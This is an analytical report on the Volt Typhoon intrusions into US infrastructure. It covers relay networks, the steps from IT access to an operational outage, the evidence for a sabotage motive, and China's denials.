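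*Inside KeyDrift* (2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes malware that UAT-11473, the separately named group whose infrastructure overlaps with Silent Train's, installed on Cisco's SD-WAN controllers. A controller tells the router at each site where to send traffic and handles the encryption keys that protect it. KeyDrift runs inside the controller's software, where it can read the messages between the controller and the routers after the controller has decrypted them. It copies the keys of sites on a list prepared in advance, then encrypts the copies and stores them for the intruders to collect. Someone who has the keys and can capture the traffic between the sites may be able to read it.

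UAT-11473 targeted organizations in satellite services, defense and aerospace technology, and policy research. The malware was built to collect keys, and Cisco Talos describes no function for shutting a network down. But KeyDrift also accepts commands, so an intruder could still use the controller for other things.

Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Cisco's researchers had already attributed exploitation of the same flaw to a group they named UAT-8616. Those attackers logged in to the controller without valid credentials and added their own device to the network. They then probably replaced the controller's software with an older version, used a known flaw in that version to gain full control, and restored the newer version. Anyone who checked the version number afterwards would have seen nothing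 wrong. The published evidence does not show whether two groups used the flaw or Cisco gave two names to parts of one operation.

The researchers found signs that the attacks went back to 2023, so attackers had been able to use the flaw for about three years. Relays make a zero-day less likely to be discovered when it is used, because defenders are less likely to notice an attack from an American address with no history of attacks. After Cisco's disclosure, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to list their Cisco SD-WAN systems, save copies and logs, install the fix and search for intruders.

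### Contractors that supply the relays

Some Chinese hacking groups get their relay networks from private companies instead of building their own. The clearest example is QTFY, whose domains US authorities seized in August 2026. QTFY is a separate operation from Volt Typhoon. It worked through a front company called Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, and its members included former Chinese military personnel, according to court records that CyberScoop describes.

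Black Lotus Labs, which helped the authorities, calls the supplier a "quartermaster" and says that various Chinese hacking groups used its services. A scanning system called QScan first found and described possible targets. On one day in 2024 it processed more than two million tasks. A customer then signed in through QTRouter, a small preconfigured device, and used a management website to choose a route to the target. Most of the high-value sectors that QScan had probed later received connections through the supplier's relays.

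Those relays, which the researchers call Fast Labyrinth, used a commercial service instead of hacked routers. The supplier bought subscriptions to the service, which people in mainland China use to get around state internet censorship. The intruders' traffic left through the same servers as the traffic of thousands of ordinary customers watching videos. The service also changed its addresses regularly, which made blocklists less useful.

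The Washington Times reports that the NSA has identified two Chinese companies other than QTFY as government contractors for a separate hacking campaign, Salt Typhoon. Shared relays make it harder for victims to tell who attacked them, because the same address may carry different groups' traffic on the same day. But sharing also gives the authorities an advantage, because when officials seized three domains and cut off access to QScan and QTRouter, that should have affected every customer at once.

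How long such an effect lasts depends on how quickly the supplier can rebuild. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes a different network, LapDogs, whose builder also supplies other Chinese groups. Security companies exposed it in 2025 and again in July 2026. Four of its control servers then shut down, but within a month the network was running on new ones.

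Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu of Dakota State University found the new servers by searching an archive for a file name they had seen on an old one. The operators had moved to new addresses but kept their file names, unusual port numbers and an oddly named security certificate. Wong and Welu concluded that blocking addresses is not enough, because the attackers expect to lose them.

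## What it would take to turn access into an outage

A stolen password and a relay near the victim are enough to log in to a utility's office network. Cutting off the water or electricity takes more. An attacker needs four things, usually in this order:

- a foothold in the IT network, such as a VPN password that still works
- a path into the OT, for example a server from which engineers log in to the plant
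- knowledge of the particular process, meaning which pump or breaker does what and what makes it stop
- a tested way to cause an effect that lasts, so that staff cannot simply switch the equipment back on

An intruder with the computing skills to get from a utility's office network into its plant still needs engineering knowledge to understand the plant. On reaching a controller, the intruder may see only a list of numbered values, with no label to show which one is the speed of a pump. Another utility with the same brand of controller may use different numbering, so what an attacker learns at one plant is of limited use at the next.

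An attacker who has never tried a command on similar equipment cannot know whether it will cause an outage or only set off an alarm, because engineers design plants to survive mistakes. Automatic protection stops a pump before it overheats, and staff can often run equipment by hand.

### How far the intruders got

At the water utility where the intruders spent nine months, the server next to the operational technology (OT) ran vCenter, which manages virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). CISA and its partners thought the intruders had probably chosen that server because it was next to the OT.

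PuTTY, which held the saved connections to the plants and wells, does not normally save the password for the machine it connects to. That may be why the agencies wrote only that the intruders "potentially" had access. But the intruders had already stolen credentials from the domain controller, and some remote administration passwords were readable as plain text. The intruders could probably have logged in to the equipment, although the agencies do not report that they did.

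The intruders also copied files from the utility's file server. The agencies' account of this refers readers to their passage on the stolen control-system diagrams, so the diagrams may have come from this utility. A diagram shows how a plant fits together, but not how it is running on a given day or how its operators would respond to a fault.

The agencies describe one compromise in which the intruders entered a control system and could have moved to a second, but give no date, duration or industry. They also do not name the type of control system, which could have been a minor one. Their examples of what OT access makes possible range from tampering with the air-conditioning in server rooms to disrupting energy and water controls. In some cases the group could also have viewed the surveillance cameras at infrastructure sites. The control-system compromise proves that the intruders had a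 path into OT at one victim, but not that they knew what to do once inside.

The case with the clearest dates is an intrusion at an American electric utility. In February 2024, Lee of Dragos told reporters that Voltzite had stayed hidden there "for well over 300 days". Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity* describes the utility as midsize and does not name it. According to Lee, the intruders never left the IT network but were clearly trying to get into the OT network, and they stole data about control systems and the location of equipment.

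The victim was probably Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility serving two towns in Massachusetts. Dragos named it in a 2025 case study. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders had been in Littleton's network since February 2023 and that the breach came to light that November, just before Thanksgiving. The timing, the length of the stay and the stolen data all fit Lee's account. But Dragos calls Littleton small, so the match is not certain.

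The figure of 300 days is also slightly too high for those dates. Even if the intruders arrived on 1 February, only 294 days had passed by the day before Thanksgiving. Dragos may have rounded the number or counted the time it took to remove the intruders.

The intruders at Littleton were close to reaching the utility's OT. Dragos found them using Remote Desktop and Windows file sharing "close to the utility's OT", and the utility had been mixing IT and OT traffic on the same network. Dragos' case study is a sales document that credits its products with helping to find the intruders, so the company had a reason to make the intrusion sound serious. Even so, the case study does not claim that they entered the OT, and ITPro's *300 days under the radar* describes them as having access to the IT environment.

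According to SecurityWeek, the intruders were looking for OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. The group took layout data from many other victims too. Utilities keep it in geographic information systems (GIS), which record where lines, substations and water mains are. The data helps an attacker choose a substation, but the attacker still has to find out how to switch it off.

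### Inside the control loop

Dragos made a stronger claim in February 2026, when Lee told reporters that Voltzite had been "getting inside the control loop" during 2025, according to SoylentNews.

A control loop keeps a physical quantity, such as the pressure in a pipeline, near a target value. A sensor repeatedly measures the pressure, and a controller compares each measurement with the target and adjusts the speed of a pump. Operators watch the process on a screen and can change the target. Engineers program the controller from another computer, the engineering workstation, which may also hold the plant's configuration files and alarm settings.

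Someone who controls part of this loop could raise the target pressure, send the pump a false command, or replace the sensor's reading so that the controller responds to the wrong pressure. Many industrial processes also shut down automatically when a reading passes a safety limit, so an attacker who knows the limit could cause an outage by faking a reading beyond it.

Voltzite was collecting this kind of information. According to Dragos, after reaching engineering workstations through cellular gateways, the group manipulated the software there to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which conditions would make the process shut down. Tonkin points out that copying configuration files looks like ordinary troubleshooting, so staff have little reason to question it.

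Dragos's accounts differ on where this happened. Its press release mentions pipeline operations, while Tonkin's slides mention electricity organizations. Both may be correct, since the group could have used the same type of gateway to enter companies in both industries.

Lee's phrase suggests more than the evidence Dragos describes. An intruder can change a control loop from an engineering workstation, but Voltzite apparently used one to read files. Dragos does not report that the group changed a target value, faked a reading or sent a command to a pump. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes the company's finding that the group was "directly interacting with OT network-connected devices" and stealing sensor data. That is closer to sabotage than stealing documents from an office server, but it does not amount to operating the plant.

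Because of these intrusions, Dragos raised Voltzite to Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a two-stage model of attacks on industrial control systems (ICS). In Stage 1, attackers break in and gather information. SecurityWeek describes Stage 2 as the ability to develop and test attacks on the control systems. The label could therefore apply to a group that has just begun to develop an attack or one that has an attack ready. It is also unclear when Voltzite qualified, because in 2025 SecurityWeek had already listed Volt Typhoon among the groups with Stage 2 capabilities.

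Dragos sells OT security, so it has an incentive to overstate the threat, but in February 2024 it said it had not seen Voltzite show any ability to disrupt OT, Dark Reading reports. Its stronger statement two years later therefore probably reflects something new its investigators saw, though outsiders cannot check it.

The intruders had some kind of foothold in all of these cases. The public evidence differs on the path into OT and on what they knew about the process:

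| Case | Time in the network | Path into OT | Knowledge of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | At least nine months, dates not given | Probable, through saved connections | Diagrams, if they came from this victim |
| Unnamed organization | Not given | Yes, into one control system | Not given |
| Littleton | February to November 2023 | Close to the OT, but no reported entry | Sought operating procedures and grid layout data |
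| Electricity and pipeline organizations | During 2025, durations not given | Yes, to engineering workstations | Configuration files and alarm data |

None of the four cases shows that the group has a tested way to cause a lasting outage. But testing might leave no trace on a victim's systems, because a state with the configuration files could buy the same controllers, build a copy of the process in a laboratory and practice on that.

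### Ukraine and Poland

Attackers have caused outages through control systems before. Dragos attributes the best-known cases to Electrum, the group that overlaps with Russia's Sandworm.

In December 2015, Electrum attacked three Ukrainian companies that distribute electricity to local customers. The attackers had been in the companies' networks for at least six months before they used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers. American investigators who later traveled to Ukraine estimated that about 225,000 customers lost power. Staff restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but repairing the damaged control systems took much longer.

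A year later, Electrum used malware called CrashOverride to attack a transmission substation near Kyiv. The malware could send commands to the breakers automatically, so nobody had to operate them one at a time. Tonkin says the attack affected hundreds of thousands, presumably of people or customers. The power was off for only about an hour, a shorter outage than the earlier, less sophisticated attack caused.

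The December 2025 attack on Poland, which Dragos attributes to Electrum with only moderate confidence, cut off no customers. It targeted combined heat and power plants and the systems that manage wind and solar generation. Tonkin reports that the attackers had access to operational control systems and disabled communications at several sites, but gives no preparation or recovery times.

The attackers in Poland had a foothold, a path to their targets and a practiced team, but they didn't cause an outage. Tonkin thinks the design of Poland's grid protected it. More than half of the country's electricity came from coal and other thermal plants, whose heavy spinning generators slow sudden changes in the grid's frequency and give operators time to react. Strong connections to neighboring countries also helped. He warns that a grid with more wind and solar power would have less of this protection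 and more small sites for an attacker to enter.

Volt Typhoon has had enough time to prepare an attack like the one in 2015. It was in Littleton's network for longer than the six months Electrum is known to have spent in the Ukrainian companies' networks, and the American agencies found signs of five years of access at some victims. But Volt Typhoon spent much of that time in IT systems, so time in a network is a poor measure of its readiness. Electrum has also had ten years of practice on working power grids, while nobody has publicly reported an outage caused by Volt Typhoon.

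Even an experienced group has to study each new target. Kamacite, which gains access for Electrum, scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025. Help Net Security reports that Kamacite looked for operator screens, motor drives, power meters and cellular gateways, which together make up most of a control loop. Dragos found no evidence that the scanning led to a break-in.

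### Many small outages

An attacker could slow an American military response without causing a national blackout. A dozen outages in towns the military depends on could cause more delay than a much larger outage elsewhere. McLaughlin reports that officials think losing power or access to ports could be enough to prevent a quick response. Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell that he was particularly concerned about the grids serving key military installations.

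The main counterargument is that the effects would be local, brief and hard to time. Attackers would have to prepare each outage separately, because each plant has its own process to learn. An attack on a control plane could reach many organizations at once and might disrupt their communications, but the attackers would still have to learn which breaker to open at each one. The Polish case suggests that a strong grid can absorb the loss of several small sites. McDonnell writes that the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

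How long the outages would last is harder to judge. The Ukrainian cases suggest hours. In discussion exercises that Dragos ran with electricity companies in 2025, participants had major difficulty detecting an attack but no major difficulty recovering from it. Yet Tonkin also gives recovery times of one to three weeks across the organizations that Dragos has assessed or helped. The difference may partly be that companies can restore service before they repair their computers. The Ukrainian companies restored power long before their control systems worked normally again. Doing so requires enough people who can run the equipment by hand to cover every site.

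Staff also need to recognize that they are under attack. If they mistake a false reading for a broken sensor, they may restart a pump and the attacker may stop it again. According to Tonkin, Dragos found that 82 percent of organizations have no criteria for deciding when an equipment problem should lead to a cyber investigation. The first outage in a coordinated attack might therefore look like an ordinary fault for hours, although several outages on the same day would be hard to explain that way.

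Criminals who encrypt a company's computers and demand payment to restore them can disrupt a plant for days without detailed knowledge of how it works. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organizations hit by ransomware in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers, and Lee says ransomware groups are causing outages of several days. According to Help Net Security, the disruption often comes through servers at the edge of the OT network that run virtual machines for the plant. At the water utility in the advisory, Volt Typhoon had reached a server that manages virtual machines. An intruder with full control of that server might be able to delete them.

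Attackers could delete a water plant's servers without understanding its pumps, and staff would then have to rebuild the servers. This would not necessarily stop the water, because controllers can often keep running without the servers and operators may be able to take over by hand. But it makes the lack of evidence that the attackers have tested an attack somewhat less reassuring, at least for plants that cannot operate for long without their computers.

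The objection about timing is stronger, because footholds decay and checking them risks discovery, so an attacker cannot be sure which ones will work on a given day. Suppose a state has prepared attacks on 100 utilities, each with a 30 percent chance of working on the chosen day. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the state can expect about 30 outages, and almost always between 20 and 40. But the chance of cutting power at any particular utility is only 30 percent. Even if the state has three independent ways to cut power to one port, each with a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent.

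These figures are invented, and the chances would not be independent, because attacks that rely on the same software flaw or relay network could all fail after one disclosure. Still, a state with access to many utilities could be fairly confident of causing some disruption, but much less confident of causing it where its military plans require.

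## How officials concluded that the access was meant for a crisis

The claim that Volt Typhoon is holding its access for a crisis is an inference. No government has published a Chinese order, plan or intercepted message that states the purpose. American officials reasoned mainly from four observations:

- Many of the victims hold few secrets that a foreign government would want.
- The intruders took little except credentials and information about operational technology (OT).
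- They came back for years without causing damage.
- Many of the victims are in places that would matter in a Pacific war.

Spying could explain any one of these, but officials argue that it does not easily explain all four in the same campaign.

### Who the victims were

The Washington Post published an early list of victims in December 2023. American officials and security specialists told the newspaper that hackers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army had entered the systems of about two dozen critical organizations over the previous year. Anonymous sources said the victims included a large port on the West Coast, a Hawaiian water utility and at least one oil and gas pipeline. Several victims, including some electric utilities, were outside the United States.

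The Post does not name the port or say which of its systems the hackers entered. Officials said only that none of the intrusions had affected industrial control systems or caused a disruption. Some Americans also worry about what manufacturers might build into Chinese-made port cranes, but that is a separate concern because it requires no break-in, and the Post's report does not mention cranes.

The security company Recorded Future saw computers that Volt Typhoon had used try to connect to internet domains of Texas's grid operator and utility regulator in August 2023. There is no evidence that the hackers got in.

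On Guam, Microsoft had reported victims without naming them, and the Post's sources said that they included telecommunications firms. Later reporting on Silent Train, the group's second relay network, added more kinds of victim. The public record by sector looks like this:

| Sector | Reported targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Telecommunications firms on Guam; telecommunications and satellite providers targeted through Silent Train | Break-ins |
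| Energy | An oil and gas pipeline; the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts; the Texas grid operator | Break-ins at the pipeline and Littleton, an attempt in Texas |
| Water | A utility in Hawaii; the unnamed utility in the advisory by CISA and its partners | Break-ins, with a probable route to the OT at the unnamed utility |
| Transport | A West Coast port; rail and aviation organizations | A break-in at the port; few details on the others |
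| Government, defense and research | Government bodies, defense contractors and universities with military ties | Break-ins, with few details on what the intruders took |

The list may count one victim twice, because the Hawaiian utility could be the unnamed one in the advisory. It also includes only intrusions that somebody discovered and chose to describe, so it may not represent the whole campaign.

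### What the victims had worth stealing

Officials told the Post that the facilities held little intelligence of political or economic value. They concluded that the only reason to hack them was to be able to disrupt or destroy something later. They also relied on "intelligence collection", which they did not describe. The NSA can look inside foreign networks, so the government may have direct evidence of China's intentions that it cannot publish. Outsiders can judge only the argument based on the facilities' low intelligence value.

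That argument works by elimination, so it fails if there is another good reason to enter a small utility. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, suggested that the hackers may have entered some smaller victims opportunistically, hoping to move on to their larger customers. He said these victims had no immediate connection to a service on which many Americans depend. In that case, the hackers might have wanted either to spy on the larger customer or to sabotage it, and the smaller victim's lack of secrets is little evidence of which.

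An older case shows how hard it is to infer purpose from a single victim. In 2012 a hacker stole control-system data from Telvent, a Canadian company whose software remotely operated major gas pipelines in North America. The security company Mandiant traced the theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The Post reports that the US government could not tell at the time whether China wanted intelligence or was preparing for disruption. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that until recently China had shown no sign of laying the ground for disruptive attacks on Western infrastructure. That claim is too strong, because the Telvent theft could have been an early step toward such an attack.

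The observation that the intruders took little needs qualifying. CISA and its partners cite industry reports that the group does not exfiltrate data, meaning copy it out of the network, and call these reports consistent with their own observations. But their advisory also describes the theft of account databases and the probable theft of files from a file server. The agencies presumably meant that the group does not take customer records, contracts or email in bulk, as a spy would. They say more carefully elsewhere that the group "primarily" collects information that would help it cause physical effects.

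The control-system diagrams from the file server fit that description. At another victim, the intruders looked through folders of construction drawings, which also fit, and material on security testing, which would help an intruder with any purpose. The case would be considerably weaker if the group were found to have copied large amounts of correspondence from utilities. Investigators might have missed such thefts, because the group deletes logs and old records disappear on their own.

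### Years of visits without damage

The group's patience alone is weak evidence that the access was meant for a crisis, because spies also try to keep their access for years, and many never damage anything. Microsoft took the group's stealth and its effort to remain in networks as signs that it intended to spy.

The agencies' argument depends on what the intruders did after obtaining working accounts. They did little except study the network, and they returned mainly to renew their credentials. Spies who maintain access to a network usually want information that keeps changing, such as a minister's email. A water utility has little such information, so repeated visits to one are harder to explain as spying. Evidence that the intruders collected new documents on each visit would suggest spying instead.

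The absence of an attack is weak evidence for or against the conclusion that the access was meant for a crisis. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Michael Poznansky of the US Naval War College compare the case with that of Russia, which the American government accused in 2018 of entering energy, nuclear, water and aviation networks, among others. They write in *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (2025) that Russia did not appear to have used that access for an attack, despite fears that it would when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A state can therefore prepare for sabotage and then leave the access unused, even during a war in which the United States supports its enemy.

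### Guam, Hawaii and the Pacific

Guam is the American territory closest to the Taiwan Strait, and Hawaii is home to the US Pacific Fleet. Officials told the Post that the hackers' interest in Hawaii, a port and logistics centers suggested that China wanted to be able to slow the movement of American troops and equipment in a conflict over Taiwan. Morgan Adamski of the NSA confirmed that the activity appeared to focus on the Indo-Pacific region, including Hawaii.

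Help Net Security reports that Silent Train most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which all have large military installations. Hawaii is stronger evidence of a military motive than the other two because it has fewer than 1.5 million people. California and Texas are the two most populous states and would be near the top of almost any list of American hacking victims. The published accounts do not give the number of victims in each state, so it is unclear how unusual the pattern is.

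Littleton, a small utility in Massachusetts, fits the pattern poorly because it is far from the Pacific. The electric utilities abroad also fit poorly, unless they serve American forces or allies. The location argument would be much weaker if a full list showed that victims were distributed across the country in the same way as utilities with unpatched firewalls.

Military bases are also targets for espionage. A telecommunications company on Guam may carry messages that Chinese intelligence would like to read, so its location alone does not show whether the intruders want to intercept communications or disrupt them.

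Chinese military writings supply a motive for attacking infrastructure. Joe McReynolds of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, told the Post that some he has seen discuss combining air and missile strikes with attacks on command networks, critical infrastructure, satellites and military logistics, including in amphibious invasions. He thinks they are clearly about Taiwan, although they do not say so. The writings show that Chinese officers have considered such attacks, but they do not connect Volt Typhoon to any plan.

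### How the observations combine

Together, the four observations are weaker evidence of preparation for sabotage than their number suggests. Suppose that spying and preparation for sabotage seemed equally likely at first, and that each observation is three times as likely if the group is preparing for sabotage as if it is spying. If the observations are independent, the odds in favor of sabotage become 3^4, or 81, to 1.

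These observations are not fully independent, however. A spy finds little to take from an organization with few secrets, so "few secrets" and "little taken" partly overlap. Counting them as one observation reduces the odds to 27 to 1. If investigators looked hardest near Pacific bases because they already suspected preparation for a war, the location of the victims adds little evidence, and the odds drop to about 9 to 1.

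These numbers are invented, but they show why finding twenty more intrusions at small utilities near military bases would make the pattern more certain without making its purpose much clearer. Investigators would learn more about the purpose from an order, a defector's account or a tested tool for opening circuit breakers, which would be of little use to a spy.

### From moderate to high confidence

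Officials described the threat differently as the investigation went on. In May 2023, when the allies first named the group, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, spoke of China's long record of stealing intellectual property and sensitive data, TRT World reported. In December, Brandon Wales, CISA's executive director, told the Post it was "very clear" that Chinese attempts to enter critical infrastructure were meant "in part" to prepare for disruption.

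In February 2024, a joint press release published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) went further, describing a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage to pre-positioning. It said the evidence "strongly suggest[s]" preparation for attacks that would endanger Americans and hamper the military. Easterly now estimated that more victims had yet to be found, calling the known intrusions "likely the tip of the iceberg".

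Between May and February, CISA's teams worked inside victims' networks and found details missing from Microsoft's first report, including the repeated theft of account databases, the diagrams of control equipment and the five-year-old footholds. They also confirmed that the intruders had reached a control system at one victim. In December, officials had told the Post that no control systems were affected. The officials may have meant that none had stopped working, or investigators may have confirmed the intrusion later.

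In February 2023, three months before Microsoft named the group, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already written that China "almost certainly" could disrupt American infrastructure, including pipelines and railways. The office thought Beijing would consider such attacks if it feared that a major war was imminent. According to the Post, the US government had first detected Volt Typhoon a few months earlier, so the assessment may have reflected the intrusions. Officials may also have interpreted later discoveries in light of a threat they already expected.

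"Almost certainly" describes how likely something is, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. In American intelligence writing, high confidence generally means that the judgment rests on good information from several sources, and moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but thinner or less well corroborated. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage, and a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. CISA and its partners do not define "high confidence" in their advisory, and a company such as Microsoft may use it differently.

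Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. The agencies later had high confidence in a broader claim, that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks to OT and disrupt it in several sectors. The two judgments therefore don't show a simple rise in confidence about the same claim.

The agencies attached "high confidence" only to their assessment that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They gave no confidence level for their assessment that the attacks would come in a major crisis or conflict. The claim about timing therefore has less explicit support, but it is a reasonable guess, because China would gain little and risk a great deal by cutting off an American town's water in peacetime.

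### The comparison with Salt Typhoon

American officials say that Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking group, entered nine US telecommunications companies. It obtained call and text records of more than a million users, and recordings of some calls. It also reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Lonergan and Poznansky cite reports that its targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. China rejects these accusations too. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), a spokesman said that China fights hacking and opposes politically motivated disinformation.

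Lonergan and Poznansky argue that policymakers wrongly treat Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as the same problem. Salt Typhoon was espionage, whereas Volt Typhoon was what military planners call operational preparation of the environment, a broader term that includes pre-positioning. China has not yet gained the main benefit of that preparation, so the United States still has a chance to influence whether it does.

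The distinction is easy to draw between a politician's calls, which are valuable to a spy, and a water utility's pump controls, which are not. It is harder to draw for the telecommunications companies that both groups entered. An intruder with an administrator's account on a carrier's router may be able to copy or redirect traffic, which is useful for spying, or erase the router's settings, which can cut off service.

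An intruder can also change purpose without breaking in again. McReynolds described the hackers as conducting reconnaissance until they receive an order to attack. Salt Typhoon could receive a similar order, and its access to telecommunications networks might then prove more disruptive than access to a small water utility. The intruders' actions so far are stronger evidence of their past instructions than of their future ones.

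American officials also have a political reason to describe Volt Typhoon as preparation for sabotage rather than as espionage. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that Washington sees Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, whereas Salt Typhoon resembles spying that the United States does itself. Officials would find it harder to object to Volt Typhoon if they called it espionage. This motive does not make the sabotage explanation false.

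### Defense contractors and universities

Silent Train's victims are the strongest public evidence against the claim that the group's targets do not fit espionage. They include defense contractors, universities with military ties, US government bodies and satellite communications providers. The contractors hold weapons designs, and the universities hold research that China might want. Help Net Security reports that the intruders used the relay network to copy data out as well as to break in, and it describes Volt Typhoon as focused on both cyberespionage and infrastructure.

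The researchers at Lumen who uncovered the network still consider the pattern consistent with preparation for a crisis. They say each kind of victim offers access to wider networks, customers or essential operations. For example, a contractor that maintains a base's communications may have a connection to the base. But consistency is a low standard, and the same list of victims is also consistent with spying on the American military.

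Some of the software the intruders targeted could also serve either purpose. It included ArcGIS, a mapping program that utilities can use to record the layout of their grids. But universities and government offices use ArcGIS too, and the published account does not identify whose installations the group attacked.

The simplest explanation is that the group, or several teams working under the same name, does both. Wales had already allowed for this with the phrase "in part". McLaughlin reports that officials think the targets suit both purposes, which is a weaker claim than that of the Post's sources in 2023, who saw only one possible reason to enter such facilities.

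The theft from the defense contractor does not overturn the agencies' judgment about the power and water utilities they examined, because it does not explain why someone stole switchgear diagrams or looked through saved connections to water wells. But the 2024 advisory's sentence about espionage is too broad, given what outsiders now know about the campaign. A newly discovered victim of Volt Typhoon cannot safely assume that the intruders were preparing for sabotage, particularly if the victim holds military research.

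### China's counter-reports

China denies that Volt Typhoon is a state group. If the hackers were criminals instead, the argument that their access was meant for a crisis would fail, because criminals have no reason to wait for a war over Taiwan.

China's case rests mainly on three reports that the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a state cybersecurity agency, published in 2024 with a national laboratory and the security company 360. The April report, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon* (2024), blamed a ransomware gang called Dark Power. The foreign ministry adopted the claim the same day. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said that no state or region sponsored the group, according to the state-run Global Times.

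CVERC started with 29 malware samples that Microsoft and the allied governments had linked to Volt Typhoon. It found 13 of them in VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files, which linked them to five internet addresses. All five addresses also appeared in a report on Dark Power by the security company ThreatMon, in a list hidden behind the picture on the back cover. CVERC concluded that the hackers were more likely to be criminals.

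The addresses cannot support that conclusion, because CVERC itself found that they were connected with many other attacks. An address that appears in many unrelated cases does not identify anyone, since it may belong to a large hosting company or to a service that ordinary software contacts.

Dark Power also behaves very differently from Volt Typhoon. By CVERC's own account, the gang steals data, encrypts the victim's files and leaves a ransom note, and it attacked at least ten organizations in March 2023 alone. Volt Typhoon returned to some victims for years, and nobody has reported it demanding money. CVERC notes that both groups use tools already present on the victim's computers, but so do many other hacking groups.

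As CVERC said, Microsoft and the allied governments had not published the details behind their attribution, but that is not evidence for a different culprit.

CVERC also alleged a financial motive. The congressional hearing on Volt Typhoon, the Justice Department's announcement about the KV-botnet and new CISA guidance all came on 31 January 2024, days before the president's budget was due. CISA's share of the budget then rose by $103 million, to $3 billion. The timing may have been deliberate, since agencies do publicize threats when they want money. But a financial motive does not explain why Microsoft and five governments named the group in May 2023, or who broke into the victims' networks.

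In its July report, CVERC cited an anonymous source at ThreatMon to claim that American intelligence had pressed the company to remove the addresses. Gökhan Yüceler, ThreatMon's technology chief, called this "entirely false and baseless" in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims about US interfering*. He said the company removed the addresses because further analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that its research did not support a link between Dark Power and Volt Typhoon. Trellix, another security company whose work CVERC had cited, also rejected the link.

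The July report also misread a statement of confidence, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. Mandiant had "medium confidence" that a group probing Ivanti's VPN products was Volt Typhoon, but had not directly seen Volt Typhoon break into one. CVERC took this to contradict CISA's warning that the group exploited Ivanti products. The two statements are compatible, because Mandiant was describing only what it had seen and CISA could have seen more.

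CVERC (2024) called the American account a "House of Cards farce". TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon is actually a CIA asset, China claims* reports that by October China had changed its explanation and described the group as an American asset meant to discredit China. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier story about an independent ransomware gang. The security company SentinelOne found no new evidence for the October claim (*China’s Influence Ops*).

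### The Geneva meeting

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the campaign to members of the outgoing Biden administration at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. According to the Journal's anonymous sources, the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities, airports and other targets to growing US support for Taiwan. The Benton Institute's summary of the report, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, notes that the remarks startled American officials, who were used to hearing the Chinese side blame criminals.

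The acknowledgment was much less direct than the headlines suggested. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the key passage, in which a former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. Nobody has published a transcript, and the Journal's sources may have had their own reasons for making the remarks public.

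Within days, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the account "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). He said that China had repeatedly rejected the accusations about Volt Typhoon and had briefed the United States on reports by Chinese agencies. In the next sentence he warned Washington against using Taiwan to contain China. If the Chinese officials in Geneva moved between the two subjects in the same way, the Americans might have inferred a connection that the Chinese side did not intend, or one that it intended and could later deny.

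If the American interpretation is right, the remarks support the attribution to the Chinese state and the connection with Taiwan, but they give less support to the claim about wartime sabotage. SecurityWeek reports that the American officials concluded that the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, which is a different purpose from delaying its forces once it has joined one. Jonathan Condra of Recorded Future had argued against such an interpretation in 2023, on the grounds that hackers who wanted the United States to notice them would not have worked so stealthily. Both views could be correct if China hid the intrusions while it could and used them as a warning only after the United States had exposed them.

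## Why a state would hold access instead of using it

According to a 2023 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, attacking American infrastructure in peacetime would serve no purpose and would bring severe American retaliation, in cyberspace or by military force. It would also use up the access. A state can instead save its access for a time when an outage would be worth the retaliation and the loss of access.

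Access that China holds without using could serve four purposes:

- slowing an American deployment to defend Taiwan
- causing public alarm in the United States
- deterring the United States from intervening, by threatening an attack
- keeping the option of an attack open, without a decision to carry one out

One foothold can serve all of them, but they call for different targets, timing and degrees of secrecy.

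### Delay and alarm

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in its 2025 annual threat assessment (ODNI, 2025) that Beijing could consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure and military assets if it believed a major conflict was imminent. Beijing would aim to deter American military action by impeding decisions in Washington, "inducing societal panic" and interfering with the deployment of forces.

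In its latest assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (March 2026) wrote that the United States would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyberattacks if it intervened in a war over Taiwan.

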